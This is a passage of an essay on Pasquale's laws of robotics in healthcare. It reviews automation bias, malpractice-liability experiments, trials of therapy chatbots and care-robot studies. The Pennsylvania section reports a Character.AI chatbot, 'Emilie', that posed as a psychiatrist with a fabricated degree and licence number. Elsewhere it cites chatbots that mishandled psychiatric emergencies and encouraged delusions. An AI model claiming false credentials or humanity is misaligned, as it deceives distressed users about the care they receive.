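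Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds in medicine, review by doctors could start to make some diagnoses worse as AI improves. The breast screening results suggest that this won't happen everywhere, because a reviewer who is no better than the AI overall can still catch mistakes the AI misses.

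### Automation bias and loss of skill

Reviewers can catch software's mistakes only if they don't simply copy its recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Expertise gave some protection, as Pasquale would hope, but the experts still got most of the misleading cases wrong.

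Training doctors to use AI may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had such training. Doctors who saw only correct advice from a chatbot scored 85%, while those who saw advice with errors planted in half the cases scored 73%.

Doctors may also lose skill by working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain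 some of the drop.

The Polish result is a problem for Pasquale's argument about skilled backups. The AI in these clinics was complementary, in that a doctor performed every examination and decided what to remove. If the doctors did lose skill, keeping them in charge was not enough to prevent it. Hospitals could have doctors do some procedures without AI, but those patients would lose the benefit of its help.

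### Jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor who suspects that the software is wrong also has to be willing to overrule it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that malpractice law could discourage this. The main experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for that case:

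| What jurors learned about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the other case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when AI had found the abnormality. Jurors who learned how often the AI was wrong were less likely to blame a radiologist for disagreeing with it.

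Jurors can reasonably hold a correct warning against a doctor who dismissed it, but they see only the dismissals that went wrong. When a radiologist rightly ignores a false alarm, no patient is injured and the radiologist gets no credit. A radiologist who accepts the false alarm orders another scan, which costs money and worries the patient but rarely leads to a lawsuit. The safest course for the radiologist is therefore to agree with the AI whenever it finds something. As Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you".

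Experiments on treatment decisions have had more reassuring results. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. American participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, a doctor who followed it scored 5.45 and one who rejected it scored 4.74. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the scores were 5.16 for following it and 5.03 for rejecting it, which the researchers counted as equivalent. German doctors and laypeople also judged rejection more harshly only when the AI had recommended standard care. The American study repeated an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer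 (2021), and its results matched theirs.

Doctors therefore seem freer to disagree with the AI about treatment, where Pasquale's argument from value judgments applies, than about what a scan shows. In the treatment experiments, the doctor who fared worst had rejected both the AI's advice and ordinary medical practice.

All of this evidence comes from people who read short case descriptions, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating as a jury. Real verdicts are scarce. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, had seen almost no lawsuits involving AI by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). But fear of a lawsuit can change how doctors behave, even if few patients sue. Anderson's colleague Deepika Srivastava told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors might face blame either for not using AI or for relying on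 it too heavily.

Pasquale's proposals would only partly help. The mock jurors were more sympathetic to radiologists when they learned the software's error rates, but Pasquale relies on strict liability to make vendors disclose those rates, and it would not cover software that only assists a radiologist. Courts or regulators would need to require disclosure for these tools too.

Hospitals could also have radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In a follow-up experiment with 282 mock jurors, 53% thought a radiologist who worked this way had failed in the duty of care, compared with nearly 75% when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already on it. Forming an opinion first might also reduce automation bias, though the experiment did not test that. But reading every scan twice would use up some of the time that AI is supposed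 to save.

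## Therapy apps and care robots

A biopsy can eventually show whether a radiologist or an AI read a scan correctly. Therapy and personal care have no equivalent test, and part of their value may lie in the relationship with whoever provides them. Pasquale therefore worries about more than errors here, and objects to machines designed to pass as people.

### The rule against counterfeiting humanity

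The second of Pasquale's four laws is that robotic systems and AI "should not counterfeit humanity". He likens chatbots that fool people to forged money. A few forged notes hurt only the people left holding them, but enough of them reduce the value of real money. He told Joseph that human relationships will lose value in the same way if societies let machines freely mimic people's emotions, speech and appearance.

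Pasquale also thinks counterfeiting is unfair. In *Las nuevas leyes de la robótica* (2024), the Spanish edition of *New Laws of Robotics*, he argues that the counterfeiter benefits from seeming to take a personal interest in someone without taking one. His example is Google's telephone assistant, which often said "um" while making appointments, so that a call from a very powerful company sounded like one from a hesitant secretary.

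The rule still allows many machines. Pasquale doesn't mind a talking toy dragon if the child understands that it is a toy, and he thinks the law should respect people who prefer machine substitutes in their private lives.

The comparison with money supports little more than a duty to disclose. Toy banknotes don't weaken a currency, because nobody mistakes them for real ones. Similarly, a chatbot clearly labelled as software doesn't deceive anyone about what it is, however warm its replies. But Pasquale is also uneasy about software that simulates feelings, and a label doesn't remove that worry, because someone can know she is typing to a program and still feel that it cares about her.

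### Whose interests does a therapy app serve?

Pasquale's *Who is Your Therapy App Working For?* (2018), an essay for the law blog Balkinization, retells the story of ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it in the 1960s to imitate a therapist who mostly reflects the patient's own words. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come and talk to it, ELIZA repeated the sentence with the pronouns switched. The staff and academics who tried ELIZA at MIT presumably knew it was a program, but they confided in it so readily that Weizenbaum stopped working on it. He feared that it could displace richer kinds of therapy.

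By 2018 Britain's National Health Service was recommending at least 14 apps for depression and anxiety. Pasquale cites a study that found it impossible to determine the clinical value of more than 85% of the health service's accredited mental health apps. Only two of the apps studied used validated measures.

Better trials could fix that problem, but they could not resolve Pasquale's other objection. He imagines a worker who tells a therapy app that she feels underpaid and undervalued. The app might encourage her to ask for a raise or to be content with what she has. It might also stay neutral and keep asking why she is unhappy. If her employer supplied the app, the employer would probably prefer that it encourage her to be content.

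If the employer tested two versions of the app, workers taught acceptance might report less distress after three months, while those taught assertiveness might earn more but feel more anxious after arguing with their managers. A trial could measure these effects but couldn't show which version was better, because that depends on what the therapy is for. Pasquale accepts that users' reports of well-being might be an uncontroversial measure, but he warns that companies and governments increasingly tie wellness to productivity.

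How an app makes money can also shape the treatment. An app that sells advertising earns more when users keep coming back, so its owner has little reason to help them need it less. The owner of a subscription app has less reason to maximise the time users spend on it, but Pasquale expects the owner to find other ways to manipulate them.

This argument is strongest for everyday unhappiness, and Pasquale presents it that way. Almost everyone would agree that an app for suicidal patients should reduce suicide attempts. Human therapists have financial motives too, since one who charges by the session gains from a slow recovery, and an employer can hire a counsellor as easily as it can license an app. But therapists have professional duties to their patients and can lose their licences. An employer would also have to persuade each counsellor separately, whereas a single software update could change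 the advice that every worker receives. To address this, Pasquale wants most apps to be tools for responsible professionals.

### An addiction app at two in the morning

In *The Price of Autonomy*, Pasquale describes a counsellor who asks a patient with a substance use disorder to record her cravings and moods in an app. The app also recommends what to do when the counsellor cannot be reached. If that advice is wrong for this patient and somebody gets hurt, Pasquale says, a court might divide responsibility between the app's maker and the professional who prescribed it, once the court has a clear theory of what the maker owes.

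Which of Pasquale's two liability rules applies to the app seems to depend on the time of day. While the counsellor reads the patient's entries and decides what to do, the app is complementary, and the patient would have to prove negligence. At two in the morning, no clinician can review the advice before she acts on it, so the app is substitutive and its maker should be strictly liable.

Holding the app's maker liable seems fair, because it chose to sell advice for the hours when no clinician is there. But the maker could avoid the risk by replacing the advice with a telephone number, and patients would be worse off if the advice had usually helped them through the night. The counsellor should bear some responsibility too, since she could have checked what the app recommends before prescribing it.

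### What trials of therapy chatbots have found

The best-known trial is of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that uses generative AI. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The Therabot group could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

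After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2. A five-point fall counts as clinically meaningful, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, which reviews the trial. The Therabot group improved by more than that, but the difference between the groups was only about 3.5 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more in the Therabot group.

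The trial shows that Therabot helped more than waiting did, but it didn't compare Therabot with a therapist. Staff also checked Therabot's replies after it sent them, much as physicians would in phase two of Utah's prescription trial. The Therabot staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. A company that sold a similar chatbot without such staff could not assume that it would be as safe.

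A larger trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* by Shoshani, Gurfinkel, Kor and colleagues (2026), did include human therapists. It assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai had reduced anxiety by about 2.2 points more than group therapy, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*. But group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so it was a weak comparison. Kai did not help with post-traumatic stress.

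*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at Kai's maker. The students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. That may mean they no longer needed it, or that the app was displacing therapists, as Weizenbaum feared. Shoshani wants clinicians to monitor such chatbots and take over in a crisis.

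The students found Kai as warm and professional as the human therapists, and those who felt a stronger bond with it improved more. If the bond caused the improvement, the simulated concern that Pasquale distrusts helps the treatment work. But improvement could also strengthen the bond, because people who are getting better may think more kindly of whatever they are using.

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested the effect of deception in a Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. People in an online therapy course received written feedback on their exercises from therapists or AI, and the researchers told some participants the truth about the source and lied to others. Neither the real source nor the claimed one made a detectable difference to symptoms or to the patients' bond with whoever they thought was helping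 them.

The result is less striking than it sounds. The researchers recruited 263 people instead of the planned 480, so they could have missed a real difference, and many participants doubted what they had been told. Neither kind of feedback detectably improved on the course alone. A psychologist reviewed every AI message before it went out and changed none. When the trial ended, only about 20% of participants accepted the offer to learn who had written their feedback.

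Deceiving patients can wrong them even if it doesn't measurably worsen their symptoms, and Pasquale's rule doesn't depend on such harm. The Swedish trial suggests that patients would lose little from a ban on deception, since those who believed they had AI feedback seemed to do about as well as those who didn't.

### People who have no therapist

Many people who use a chatbot are not choosing it over a therapist. Only 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment, according to figures cited in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026). Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work on Therabot, says in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that nothing replaces in-person care, but there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around".

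Some people also prefer a machine. In the Swedish trial, 13% of participants said they preferred feedback from AI, 49% preferred a human and 37% had no preference. People may find it easier to tell a computer about something shameful.

Pasquale's exception for less developed health systems could reasonably extend to people who cannot get a therapist. His reply is that cheap apps appeal to governments that want to cut costs, and over time a government that can offer everyone a chatbot may train fewer therapists. That is a good reason to keep funding therapists, but a weak reason to deny a chatbot to someone who will otherwise get no help this year.

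### Illinois restricts AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in "therapeutic decision-making". Reason's *Maybe AI Therapists Will Suck. That Doesn't Mean We Should Ban Them* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker said the law would protect patients from unqualified products while "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The writer Greg Beato complained to the magazine that officials had talked about safety without mentioning how many people in Illinois go untreated because therapists are scarce and expensive.

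The ban resembles Pasquale's law that AI should complement professionals, but it is stricter than his liability rule, which would let a company sell AI therapy and make it pay for any harm. Besides liability, he has called for licensing and insurance rules to shape mental health apps.

Pasquale would need a better argument than Pritzker's remark about jobs. In *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, an interview with the lawyer Sandeep Vaheesan, he says that a teacher who opposed educational AI just to keep a salary would not have a good argument. By the same standard, the Illinois law has to be good for patients.

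The evidence on the dangers of AI therapy is mixed. A writer for Reason sees no clear evidence that it is dangerous enough to ban. But in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen cite tests in which chatbots mishandled psychiatric emergencies and encouraged delusions. Families have also sued over deaths, including that of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. A trial with a hundred closely monitored users can show an average benefit but miss rare, severe harms.

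A ban on AI therapists may also have less effect than it seems, because people can take the same problems to a general chatbot. In Kuta's small trial of 147 adults, a purpose-built therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT both reduced depression on one of two scales, compared with no treatment. The therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

### Pennsylvania and the chatbot with a medical licence

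Pennsylvania's case is closer to Pasquale's rule against counterfeiting. In May 2026 the State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. The lawsuit concerns Emilie, a chatbot described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When a state investigator wrote of feeling sad and empty, the chatbot raised the possibility of depression and offered to book an assessment. Its messages included claims of a degree from Imperial College London and seven years of practice, along with an invented Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with the chatbot about 45,500 times by mid-April.

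The comparison with forged money fits this case well, because patients accept a medical licence without checking it, much as shopkeepers accept banknotes, since forgeries are rare. The company replies that it uses "robust disclaimers" to tell users not to rely on its characters for professional advice. A general disclaimer seems a poor answer to a specific false licence number, especially when the user is in distress.

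Pennsylvania does not allege that Emilie injured anyone or gave inaccurate answers. Pasquale's liability rules require an injured patient, so they could not apply here, but a licensing board can act on the false claim alone.

Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen doubt that many future cases will be this easy. Companies can stop their chatbots from claiming credentials without otherwise changing the conversations. A state would then have to show that the conversation itself was medical practice, which is difficult when a single exchange can be emotional support, diagnosis and therapy at once. Pasquale's rule against counterfeiting has the same limit, because a chatbot that discloses that it is software could still give the underpaid worker the advice her employer wants.

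### Bad news from a robot

Care robots raise some of the same questions in physical form. In an interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger, published by Brooklyn Law School, Pasquale imagines a family waiting outside an intensive care unit. A robot rolls out, announces that the patient has a "95% likelihood of dying within ten days", and asks whether they would like to explore ending treatment.

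This robot isn't designed to pass as human, and Pasquale accepts that its prediction could be very useful, but he objects to the lack of human connection. He thinks taking the family's suffering seriously requires a person, even if the robot is cheaper and more efficient.

Selinger answered with a case from 2019, in which a doctor on a video screen told a hospital patient that he did not have long to live. Selinger and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought the main wrong was that the patient had not agreed to hear such news that way. A human doctor delivered the news and it still went badly, so Pasquale's first law would not have been enough. Consent could also justify an exception to that law, for example when a patient would rather read the odds alone before discussing them.

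### Can a robot care for someone?

Pasquale told Joseph that "care is only care if it can be abandoned". An old man whose daughter sits with him all night knows she could have gone home, whereas a robot would stay because someone programmed it to.

The claim is harder to defend for carers who are not free to leave. A nurse cannot walk out on a patient mid-shift, and the law requires parents to look after their children. Many paid carers would quit if they could afford to. Pasquale could answer that the law can compel the tasks but not the concern behind them. A nurse has to change the dressing, but nobody can force her to notice that the patient is frightened and stay to talk.

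This view is more plausible, but it no longer depends on the freedom to leave. A mother who could not bring herself to abandon her child does not care any less, and programming a robot to wander off at random would not make it care more. The robot lacks any concern for the patient. Pasquale elsewhere ties feelings such as sympathy to having a living body, and that is the argument he needs here.

The kind of care a patient wants also matters. Someone who needs help getting out of bed may be happy with a machine that feels nothing, and may find it less embarrassing than a stranger. But a robot can only imitate the concern that a lonely patient wants from another person.

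### Paro, the robot seal

Paro is a furry robot for people with dementia, shaped like a baby seal. It weighs about 2.5 kilograms, moves its head and flippers when someone strokes it, and learns the name its users give it. Blake explains in *Regulating Care Robots* (2020) that Paro's developers chose a seal because few people would compare it with a pet they had known.

Pasquale asks whether we would rather have our parents "cared for" by a robot such as Paro, or have caring, well-trained professionals introduce it to them and start conversations about it. He clearly prefers the second option, in which Paro gives the carer and the patient something to do together and the concern still comes from a person. He also wants home care to become a better-regarded profession, which would supply the trained staff.

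Paro imitates a seal but doesn't counterfeit a human. A trained carer can explain that it is a machine, but someone with severe dementia may forget this within minutes and worry that the seal is hungry. Disclosure does little for that patient, and the carer's judgment about whether Paro is comforting or upsetting her matters more.

Blake worries most about privacy. Residents of a French nursing home told a small robot called Zora secrets they would not otherwise have shared, as people once did with ELIZA. A care robot may also be able to record video and sound in a patient's bedroom.

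Trials of care robots give weaker results than trials of therapy chatbots. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including people with dementia and children. They pooled results for seven outcomes, and only overall scores for neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly. Separate scores for agitation, depression and quality of life did not. The improvement was usually no longer significant when they left out a single trial. They conclude that care robots should support human care with the help of a facilitator, not replace it.

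Reviews limited to dementia are slightly more encouraging. One analysis of 1,256 people, summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, found less agitation and more social interaction when robots were used, but no change in depression or quality of life. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* reports that quality of life improved significantly in two of seven robot studies, but declined in another among the group that used Paro.

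Little of this shows whether Pasquale is right that the benefit depends on trained staff. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing that claim. In six Japanese group homes, staff put Paro on a table, invited residents to play with it and otherwise mostly left them alone. Each home held these hour-long sessions either once or three times a week.

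After a month, carers in the homes with three sessions reported less burden than those in the homes with one. Residents' symptoms did not differ significantly. The researchers had to stop early because of Covid-19, and one of them works at the institute that developed Paro. The trial also had no group without Paro and no group in which trained staff led the sessions. Paro may therefore be of some use, at least to tired carers, without the introduction that Pasquale wants, but the trial did not measure what that introduction would have added.
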